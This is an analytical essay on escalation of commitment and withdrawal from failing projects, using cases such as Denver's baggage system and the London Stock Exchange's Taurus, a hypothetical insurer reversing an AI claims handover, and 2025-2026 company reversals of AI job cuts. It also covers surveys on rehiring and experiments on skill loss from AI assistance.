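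GAO estimated that the delay would cost the airport and the airlines about $360 million. This included $230 million in operating deficits, $37 million in lost income, and $86 million for the conventional system and changes to the automated one. Gryszkowiec attributes most of the $1 billion growth in construction costs to changes in the airport's scope. Automated baggage was only one of these changes and did not account for most of the overrun.

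The part of the system that United kept never worked well. *Denver Airport Saw the Future. It Didn't Work* (The New York Times, 2005) reported that United was about to shut it down and return to manual handling, saving $1 million a month in maintenance. United's lease still obliged it to pay the city, which owned the system, $60 million a year until 2025. United owed this money whether or not it used the system, unless the city agreed to new terms, so the payments were not a reason to keep using it. If manual handling had been $1 million a month cheaper from the start, keeping part of the automated system cost United about $125 million over ten and a half years. The true figure may be lower, because hand-held scanners had made manual handling easier to manage by 2005.

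### Four phases of getting out

Montealegre and Keil (2000), in *De-Escalating Information Technology Projects*, used the Denver case to divide withdrawal into four phases: recognising the problem, re-examining the earlier course of action, searching for an alternative, and carrying out an exit strategy. In MIT Sloan Management Review, they applied the same phases to Taurus, a London Stock Exchange project to replace paper share transfers with electronic ones. In 1986, the exchange expected to spend £6 million on Taurus. By the time it cancelled the project in March 1993, it had spent over £80 million, and financial firms in the City of London had spent an estimated £400 million preparing for the new system.

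Before an organisation can withdraw from a failing system, somebody with the power to act has to recognise that the trouble goes beyond ordinary setbacks. At Denver airport, that happened only after a public failure, press coverage and federal investigations. It took three years at the London Stock Exchange. Peter Rawlins, who became chief executive in November 1989, says he doubted Taurus from the start, but colleagues told him to leave it alone and he turned to other reforms. By the middle of 1992, the exchange had spent £14 million adapting software it had bought, 14 times the estimate, and the work was only half done. That autumn, Rawlins refused to pay for 18 more consultants and ordered an outside review.

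This phase stalls when bad news doesn't reach senior managers or when the person who brings it suffers for it. Keil and Mähring (2010), in *Is Your Project Turning into a Black Hole?*, give the example of the FBI's electronic case-file system. The bureau removed an employee who had tried to draw attention to its problems, and the bureau's director told Congress in March 2004 that they had been fixed. The FBI cancelled the system the following year, after spending $170 million.

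**Re-examining the earlier course.** The organisation now has to find out how bad things are and reconsider what it is trying to achieve. Andersen Consulting told Rawlins in December 1992 that Taurus was "not designed, let alone built" and would take another three years. In Denver, tugs and carts were an obvious answer once officials asked how to open the airport rather than how to make the baggage system work. MIT Sloan Management Review suggests that they would probably not have considered a short-term alternative if the delay had not been costing about $1 million a day.

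An organisation can avoid this phase by paying for one repair after another. *De-Escalating IT Projects* describes a British council whose supplier demanded another £150,000 to redesign the purchasing software yet again. The council paid, the problems came back, and development stopped.

**Searching for an alternative.** Rawlins wanted evidence that his opponents would accept. Another consulting firm, Coopers & Lybrand, had been overseeing Taurus, and he expected the board to trust its opinion over Andersen's, so he had a senior Coopers partner examine the project too. The partner reached much the same conclusion. Meanwhile, Rawlins' staff worked out that the exchange could manage without Taurus by keeping its old system, Talisman, while it developed a simpler replacement, later called Crest.

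Experts who support a project can block this phase by making every alternative look worse. At a European bank that Keil and Mähring call EuroBank, managers met for a full day to consider alternatives to a troubled deposit system. The bank's IT specialists explained why each would be riskier. By a follow-up meeting, the cost estimates for all the alternatives had risen, and the managers voted unanimously to continue.

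**Carrying out the exit.** Rawlins spent weeks privately preparing board members, industry leaders and the Bank of England. He told the board that he would take the blame, and he resigned on the day the exchange announced the cancellation. Webb was less careful. A United executive complained to the Los Angeles Times that the city had given the airline only an hour to review its plan, and wouldn't rule out going to court. In late September 1994, the city, United and BAE agreed that United would deal directly with BAE over the system for its concourse, so the city no longer had to make that part work. City officials protected their reputations by blaming BAE and calling the tugs and carts a backup.

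Different people usually have to do these jobs. In *Making IT Project De-Escalation Happen*, Mähring, Keil and colleagues (2008) studied a troubled Danish university administration system and identified seven roles in withdrawal, including a messenger who reports the bad news, an exit champion who pushes for withdrawal, an exit blocker who resists it and a scapegoat. Earlier studies had different findings about a project's original champion. In Royer's cases, champions tried to discredit anyone who proposed stopping, while Pan and colleagues found a champion who was crucial in turning a project around. The insurer therefore shouldn't assume that the claims director will obstruct the return of the work, and could ask her to help plan it.

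### When more than one person is committed

The Long Island Lighting Company announced the Shoreham nuclear power plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion. The company then abandoned the plant under an agreement with New York State, without ever putting it into operation. Ross and Staw (1993) chose the case for *Organizational Escalation and Exit* because almost all earlier research on escalation had looked at individuals, and they wanted to explain how a whole organisation becomes committed.

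By the later stages of such a project, commitment has spread well beyond the people who first approved it. A utility that has spent billions on one plant answers to regulators and has lenders, staff and supply plans that depend on the plant. An executive who ignored sunk costs completely would still have to find other electricity, satisfy the lenders and settle who would bear the loss. Her replacement would face the same obstacles. An agreement with the state could settle matters that no executive could decide alone.

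The same can happen on a small scale with an AI supplier. Suppose the insurer would gain $100,000 by returning the work, as in the earlier estimate, but finds that its contract includes a $150,000 fee for leaving early. Leaving would now cost it $50,000 overall. Training the claims director to ignore sunk costs won't help, because the fee isn't a sunk cost. But if the supplier expects only $60,000 of profit from the rest of the contract, it would be better off accepting an exit fee of $80,000, and the insurer would still gain $20,000 by leaving. Any fee between $60,000 and $100,000 benefits both sides, but they have to negotiate it.

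Ross and Staw also describe moving a project away from the core of the organisation, either physically or by stressing that it is peripheral. Denver did something like this when it left the automated system to United. An insurer that calls itself "AI-first" would find this harder than one that treats the claims system as one tool among many.

Shoreham was an extreme case. A remedy aimed at one manager may work well on a six-month pilot that nobody else depends on, but it becomes less likely to work as the insurer lets staff go, signs longer contracts and connects other systems to the AI.

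### Why continuing can seem reasonable

People may also keep a failing project going because each has a sensible reason to. *Rethinking Project Escalation* (Berente, Salge and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed 15 published cases of large information systems projects and found that, before approval, people justified them mostly in terms of innovation and the return on the investment. After approval, they paid more attention to costs, technical demands and managerial concerns, such as rules and who has the right to decide.

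At the insurer, the board approved the AI system because it expected savings and wanted to be ahead of its rivals. A year later, the technical team is trying to finish the database connection, the purchasing department is honouring the contract, and claims managers are following the new procedures. They may all be doing their jobs well, but none of these jobs includes checking whether the savings are still likely. A memo showing that the savings are no longer likely could circulate without anyone feeling responsible for acting on it. This is a good reason to make one person responsible for comparing the results with the original business case.

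Berente and colleagues found that managerial reasons were especially important in reducing commitment, and that outside scrutiny or new leadership could prompt this reduction. EuroBank fits the pattern, although two outside reviews criticised its deposit system without stopping it. The IT director proposed cancellation only when the incoming chief executive pressed him to cut costs and the system's total expected cost had reached about three times the approved budget. The new chief executive then held a hearing, stopped regular work for a month and cut every feature the bank didn't need, and the bank ended up with a reliable system.

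In *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational* (Zulkey, 2023), Berente says escalation is "perfectly rational by some logics." That is an easy test to pass, because people can find some standard by which almost any decision looks reasonable. The insurer may lose money by continuing even if the purchasing department is right to honour the contract. The more useful lesson is that telling people they have fallen for the sunk-cost fallacy may not persuade them, because past spending may not be their reason for continuing.

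### What case studies leave out

Researchers learned about Denver and Taurus because they were huge public failures. A manager who drops an AI tool after six bad weeks is unlikely to appear in a case study, even though she may have handled the failure better than Webb or Rawlins did.

The choice of which cases to study matters most for the claim that withdrawal needs outside pressure. Suppose that, of 100 failing projects, organisations quietly stop 70 and end another 10 after a public row. If researchers write only about those 10, every withdrawal they study will involve outside pressure, although 70 of the 80 withdrawals happened without it.

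The cases also don't show how often the recommended steps fail. For example, outside reviews helped end the commitment at Denver and the London exchange, but earlier reviews had not. Denver disregarded a 1990 warning. Coopers & Lybrand, which was also overseeing Taurus, reviewed it in August 1991 and concluded that it was still feasible, so the exchange's board extended the funding. The later reviews had more effect when an executive with the power to stop the project was already looking for a way out. A review may therefore do more to help a willing executive persuade others than to change the mind of an unwilling one.

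The four phases are also so broad that they would fit almost any planned withdrawal. People who leave a project deliberately have almost always noticed a problem and decided what to do instead, so it isn't surprising that Taurus fits a pattern drawn from Denver. A stronger test would use the phases to predict which troubled projects will get stuck. Much of the Taurus story rests on what Rawlins said afterwards. He says he offered to resign to help the board cancel the project, but he had been planning to leave that year anyway.

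Hindsight makes it hard to judge which projects should have been cancelled. Mähring and colleagues acknowledge that people may be certain only afterwards whether a project was escalating or was just in temporary trouble. If EuroBank had accepted the IT director's proposal, its deposit system would probably look like another project the bank should have cancelled sooner.

In a survey covering a wider set of projects, described by Mähring and colleagues, Keil and Robey asked 42 information systems auditors how conditions changed when a project moved from escalation to de-escalation. Seven of 12 factors from earlier research changed significantly. Organisations had set more public limits and clearer criteria for success, evaluated the project more regularly, and done more to separate the people who approved it from those who evaluated it. These results give some support to a written rule like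 the insurer's, but the auditors were recalling projects whose outcome they already knew, and an organisation that has decided to withdraw may set clearer limits as a result.

### Taking claims back from the AI system

The insurer has an advantage over Denver and the London exchange because it agreed on the test before anyone knew the result. The outside director can begin by having someone with no connection to the supplier or the claims department recheck the 39 errors. The supplier can comment on individual claims, but it shouldn't run the review, because it would have the same conflict of interest as Coopers, which judged Taurus while helping to run it.

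She will also have to create urgency. Denver was losing so much money each day that it had to act, but the insurer's six-month wait cost it $20,000 in avoidable errors, or about $3,300 a month, which is small enough to ignore. She should report that figure to the board every month until the handlers have all the work back.

Next, the insurer should work out what is failing. Suppose that 150 of the 600 test claims included a medical report, and that the system made 27 of its 39 errors on them. Its error rate was 18 per cent on those claims and under 3 per cent on the other 450. The claims director may argue that the system should keep handling claims without medical reports. She could be right, but she noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and the rule requires the insurer to take back all the work. The insurer should do so without delay, then test her idea as a new proposal.

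The insurer can still use the pattern of errors to decide which claims to return to handlers first. It should start with claims that have medical reports, because these are only a quarter of the total but account for about 70 per cent of the errors. Some handlers already settle 100 claims a month without the system, so the insurer can expand that group while it hires and retrains others. Denver had to build its manual system in a hurry, and Gryszkowiec concluded that it would have been cheaper to build one from the start.

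The insurer also has to decide who takes the blame. In a laboratory experiment by Heng and colleagues, described by Mähring and colleagues, people withdrew more readily when others, particularly their superiors, accepted blame and reassured them, provided the sunk cost wasn't too high. The chief executive could tell staff and investors that he approved the trial, that the system missed a target set in advance, and that the company is keeping its promise to stop. Forcing the claims director to resign would probably lead the next project sponsor to hide bad news.

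The insurer may need the supplier's help to export records and agree on an exit fee, which is a reason not to blame the supplier, even though that would be easier. Blaming the supplier could also hide the insurer's own mistakes, as blaming BAE drew attention away from the warnings Denver had ignored. Whatever the public statement says, the insurer should keep a frank internal account of what it knew and when.

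Once the handlers have the work back, the insurer can test the claims director's proposal on several hundred new claims without medical reports. The finance department would first have to recalculate the acceptable error rate, since the licence fees would now cover fewer claims. If the system passes, it could return in this smaller role, and the insurer would compare it with manual work again on a set date each year. United kept its part of the baggage system for ten years, so the insurer shouldn't assume a smaller role will end by itself when it stops being worthwhile. If the system fails, the insurer should end the contract on the best terms it can get and keep the cleaned records.

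## Reversals of AI handovers in 2025 and 2026, and what they cost

The invented insurer gives claims handling back to people because of a rule it wrote in advance. Several real companies have also brought people back after handing work to AI, but mostly after something went wrong. The Associated Press article *If a company wants you back after AI-related job cuts* (2026) reports that this happens often enough to have a nickname, the "AI boomerang", but that nobody knows how common it is.

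### Three companies that changed course

At the end of July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service staff because it had introduced an AI "voice bot" to sort incoming calls (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). According to ITPro, the bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But staff told their union that calls were rising, managers were offering overtime, and team leaders were answering phones. The union says the bank wouldn't be open about its call volumes, so it took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal (Finance Sector Union, *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*).

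The bank reversed the job cuts about three weeks after the announcement, but did not say it would stop using the bot. It apologised and told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The 45 staff could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take redundancy. According to the union, management admitted it hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months.

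Both sides may have been right about the calls. If other causes had added 3,000 calls a week and the bot had removed 2,000, staff would have had 1,000 more calls a week to handle, and the bank could still have credited the bot with a reduction. The bot would have worked, and the bank's mistake would have been misjudging how many people it needed.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went much further in handing work to AI before it reversed course. In 2024 it introduced a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. *ИИ-бумеранг*, a list of such reversals in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all customer requests. Klarna compared this to the work of 700 staff and froze hiring for more than a year. The assistant answered routine questions well, but customers with complicated ones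 became less satisfied.

Klarna began recruiting human representatives again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg News that the company had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs. Klarna seems to have changed course because of poor service, without a union or tribunal forcing it to. The chatbot still answers routine enquiries, according to International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*.

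Ford changed course over about three years because the automated quality systems it had increasingly relied on weren't giving it the results it wanted. Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* reports that by June 2026 Ford had hired 350 veteran engineers, many of them former employees and others from suppliers. The Associated Press describes the 350 as "hired or promoted", so some probably worked at Ford already, and Ford has not said that all of them had lost jobs to AI. Charles Poon, a Ford vice-president, said the company had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product just by giving AI its design requirements.

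Defects put pressure on Ford, whose recalls were costing $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*. The veteran engineers now run weekly design reviews, train younger staff and reprogram the AI tools. Ford still uses an AI system that checks hoses and electrical connections through more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants. In 2026 Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of faults in a car's first three months. It remained the most recalled carmaker in America, though recalls often concern older cars. Ford changed several things at once, so it's unclear from the ranking how much the engineers contributed.

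News reports use the word "boomerang" loosely. Vedomosti lists both Block and IBM as reversals. Block, an American payments company, cut more than 4,000 jobs in February 2026 because of AI and rehired at least four people a few weeks later. IBM automated about 94 per cent of its routine personnel work, then hired more programmers and salespeople. Block barely reversed its cuts, and IBM seems to have spent its savings on different work.

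### Uber's limit on coding tools

Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, when 95 per cent of its engineers were using them, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*. It now limits each employee to $1,500 a month on each tool, as an Uber spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The cap limits growth in spending without withdrawing any tools, and an engineer who uses two of them can still spend $36,000 a year.

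The overrun doesn't show that the tools were a bad buy. Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become (Willison, 2026). A more serious sign is that, according to TechSpot, Uber's chief operating officer found it hard to connect the spending to measurable improvements. The cap doesn't solve that problem, because it limits spending regardless of what the spending achieves. An engineer can waste $1,400 without reaching the cap, while a colleague who has reached it can't spend another $500 that would pay for itself. Heath's finding that people tend to stop at a budget limit even when finishing would be worth the money also applies here.

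### How many companies have reversed

Most of the statistics on reversals come from companies that sell services to employers. Robert Half, a staffing firm, earns money when companies hire. Orgvue sells workforce planning software, Visier sells workforce analytics, SHL sells employment tests, Gartner sells research and advice, and Careerminds sells help for people who have lost their jobs. Most of these firms benefit if employers believe that hasty job cuts are a mistake, though their figures may still be right.

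Robert Half surveyed more than 2,000 hiring managers for *The AI hiring paradox* and, separately, 1,365 in Canada (HRD, *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*). Orgvue surveyed over 1,000 business leaders in 2025 (Canadian HR Reporter, *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*) and published further results in March 2026 (summarised by HRTechEdge). In February 2026, Careerminds surveyed 600 personnel managers who had all made layoffs in the previous year (Tilo, 2026, *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*). SHL surveyed 1,029 American and 1,007 British workers (SmarterArticles, 2026, *AI Rebounding*). Visier used employment records instead of opinions, covering 2.4 million workers at 142 companies (Jacobs, *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short*).

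The percentages look similar, but they refer to different groups:

| Survey | Result | Percentage of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, United States, 2026 | 29% or 32% cut a role because of AI and later refilled it | All hiring managers surveyed |
| Robert Half, Canada, 2026 | 34% restored the jobs or very similar ones | Employers that had cut jobs after adopting AI |
| Orgvue, 2025 | 55% called the cuts a wrong decision | Leaders who had cut jobs because of AI, 39% of those surveyed |
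| Orgvue, 2026 | 32% rehired staff | Organisations that had cut jobs expecting AI to save money |
| Careerminds, 2026 | 68% refilled at least a quarter of the roles | Organisations that had made AI-led layoffs |
| SHL, 2026 | Nearly 20% lost a job to AI and were then asked back | All American workers surveyed |
| Visier, 2025 | 5.3% returned to their old employer | Everyone laid off, for any reason |

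The 29 and 32 per cent in the first row seem to come from the same survey. TechSpot gives 29 per cent for all employers and 32 per cent for technology alone, while International Business Times UK gives 32 per cent for all employers, possibly because someone mistook the technology figure for the total. Different wording may also explain the gap, since Patria.cz, a Czech financial site, applies the 32 per cent to "the same or a very similar role" and TechSpot applies its 29 per cent to exactly the same role. Robert Half's own page gives "3 in 10", which fits both figures. Orgvue's 32 per cent is a separate result that happens to match.

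The difference between 29 and 32 per cent matters much less than the difference between the groups they describe. If 39 per cent of organisations cut jobs because of AI and 32 per cent of those rehired, about 12 per cent of all organisations reversed. This figure is rough, because the two percentages come from different years, but it is well below Robert Half's three in ten. At the Canadian reversal rate of 34 per cent, almost nine in ten American employers would have to have cut jobs because of AI for three in ten to have reversed, which is hard to believe. In October 2025 Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders, whose field is among the easiest to automate, and only 20 per cent had reduced staff while moving to AI. The true share of employers that have reversed is probably closer to one in ten than to one in three.

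SHL's result is even harder to accept as a national figure. One in five American workers would be around 30 million people, but employers blamed AI for only about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). That count leaves out cuts that employers didn't publicly attribute to AI, but it can't be too low by a factor of 500. The headline of *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026) applies the 20 per cent to workers whom AI had replaced. That would be more believable, but it isn't what SHL measured.

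Gartner also predicted in February 2026 that half of the companies that had cut customer service jobs would refill them under new titles by 2027. This prediction is not evidence that reversals have happened.

### What the reversals say about escalation

These cases suggest that companies can reverse a decision to hand work to AI. All three publicly admitted a mistake despite the embarrassment, Commonwealth Bank within weeks. But the cases can't show how often companies wrongly stick with AI, because those companies have nothing to announce. Companies that do reverse may also keep quiet. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Associated Press that some shareholders had liked the original cuts, which makes the reversal awkward to admit.

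The surveys also don't show which organisations are keeping a failing AI system, because nobody asked. If 32 of every 100 organisations that cut jobs later rehired, the other 68 include some with failing systems and some whose AI works well. Rehiring doesn't always mean that AI failed, either, since 38 per cent of the Canadian managers who restored jobs said that business had grown.

A Gartner study bears more directly on sunk costs. Fortune (2026) reports that 80 per cent of the organisations in the study that had piloted AI or similar technology had reduced their workforce, whether or not the technology was producing returns. If managers were deciding on future value, we would expect those with poor returns to cut fewer jobs. Sunk costs could explain why they didn't, but so could a separate need to save money or investors' expectations of cuts. To separate these explanations, researchers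 would need to know how much each company had spent on adaptation, which is missing from this report and from those on Commonwealth Bank, Klarna and Ford.

Most of these companies kept using AI but narrowed its role or put more people around it. This may well be the right choice. Ford's cameras, for example, can reliably check a hose connection even if its other tools misjudge a design. But keeping part of a system can also spare managers from admitting that the whole system failed, as may have happened with Denver's baggage system. A company can tell whether the part is worth keeping by working out its forward value, as if it were a new purchase.

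### Losing the people who knew the work

The American insurer's biased handover raised its exit cost so much that returning the work was no longer worthwhile. In real companies, much of this increase comes from losing staff. Commonwealth Bank could reverse its decision cheaply because it could let the staff stay in their jobs. Ford had a harder task because many of its most experienced engineers had left before it could use their knowledge (Quartz, 2026).

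Other employers describe the same loss. Among American managers in the Robert Half survey whose organisations had rehired, 40 per cent cited institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace. In the Careerminds survey, 33 per cent said they had lost critical skills, and 28 per cent said the remaining staff couldn't fill the gap, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds*. These are opinions after the event, but they fit the view of Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, who says in KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* that organisations spend too little time learning how their work gets done and where people add value. An insurer, for example, might discover only after a claims handler has left that only she knew which repair garages inflate their bills.

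Kelly Education's *The latest trends impacting workers* reports that Careerminds also found that nearly 31 per cent of companies spent more on rehiring than they had saved from the cuts, and that another 42 per cent broke even. This suggests that most of the cuts were poor decisions. The rehiring may still have been sound, because the savings and the redundancy payments were already in the past. Refusing to rehire people because letting them go had cost so much would be another sunk-cost error.

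Rehired workers may also cost more than before. In SHL's survey, 51 per cent said they would want a substantial pay rise before returning, 42 per cent wanted assurances about job security, and 40 per cent wanted to know exactly how the employer would use AI in their role. Among the Americans, 30 per cent wanted an apology or acknowledgement from the company's leaders. Only 6.6 per cent of the Americans would refuse to return under any circumstances, according to People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI are asked to return*.

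A pay rise is expensive because it recurs. If the insurer rehires ten handlers who each earned $60,000 and now want 15 per cent more, it pays an extra $90,000 every year, and the handlers who never left may ask for the same rise. A job guarantee also makes the next handover more expensive. Holtom advises returning workers to ask for a one-year renewable contract, with a payment if the employer ends it early.

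Forrester, a research firm, expects many of the restored jobs to go to cheaper countries or come back at much lower wages, according to TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less*. A company that did this could even lower its wage bill, but it would rehire fewer of its old staff and so recover less of the knowledge it was missing.

### Skills that fade while the people stay

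A company that keeps all its staff can still find it harder to take work back from AI, because people who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). Participants solved fraction problems in the first two experiments and answered practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college entrance test, in the third. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant, GPT-5, that gave answers on request. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

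| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. They kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group and only 120 of 163 in the other group. In the second experiment, they checked everyone's ability before the AI appeared, and the gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping also became small enough to be due to chance.

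How people use the AI may affect how well they do without it. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had never had the AI. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task, although all the groups had done about equally well beforehand.

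The experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't know whether the effect lasts or builds up. Some of the gap may also reflect missed practice rather than lost skill, because the people without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many in the AI group had copied answers. Missing an afternoon of practice would hardly matter to a claims handler with ten years' experience, but it could matter if she spent a year only approving an AI system's proposals.

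Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen AI finish a task in seconds, doing it themselves feels like more work, so each use makes the next more attractive. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, reliance could grow with each use, as the theory of escalation predicts, even among people who had spent nothing on AI and had no decision to defend.

Evidence from experienced professionals is closer to the insurer's situation but weaker in design. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel, at several centres in Poland. They asked whether doctors' detection rates without AI fell after the doctors had been exposed to it. Writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, they warn that doctors risk losing skill. But the study was observational. Doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and changes in patients or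 workload could also affect how many growths they find. Liu and colleagues cite the study as an example of the correlational evidence that led them to run experiments.

### Why an early exit is cheaper

These costs build up over time. In the first weeks after a handover, the staff are usually still there and know how to do the work. After several months, some have found other jobs, but the company can still contact them. Careerminds found that more than half of the companies that rehired for at least a quarter of the roles did so within six months. After a few years, people have retired or changed careers, those who stayed are out of practice, and new staff have never done the work without AI. The company then has to pay for both recruitment and training, with fewer people left who can teach.

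The cost of abandoning an AI system depends less on how long it has run than on a few particular steps, such as making the handlers redundant or no longer training new ones. The insurer could run its system for a year and add little to that cost if it kept enough handlers in practice, or it could double the cost in a month by dismissing them. It should therefore delay the redundancies until the system has passed its test, and count the handlers' wages until then as part of the cost of the trial.
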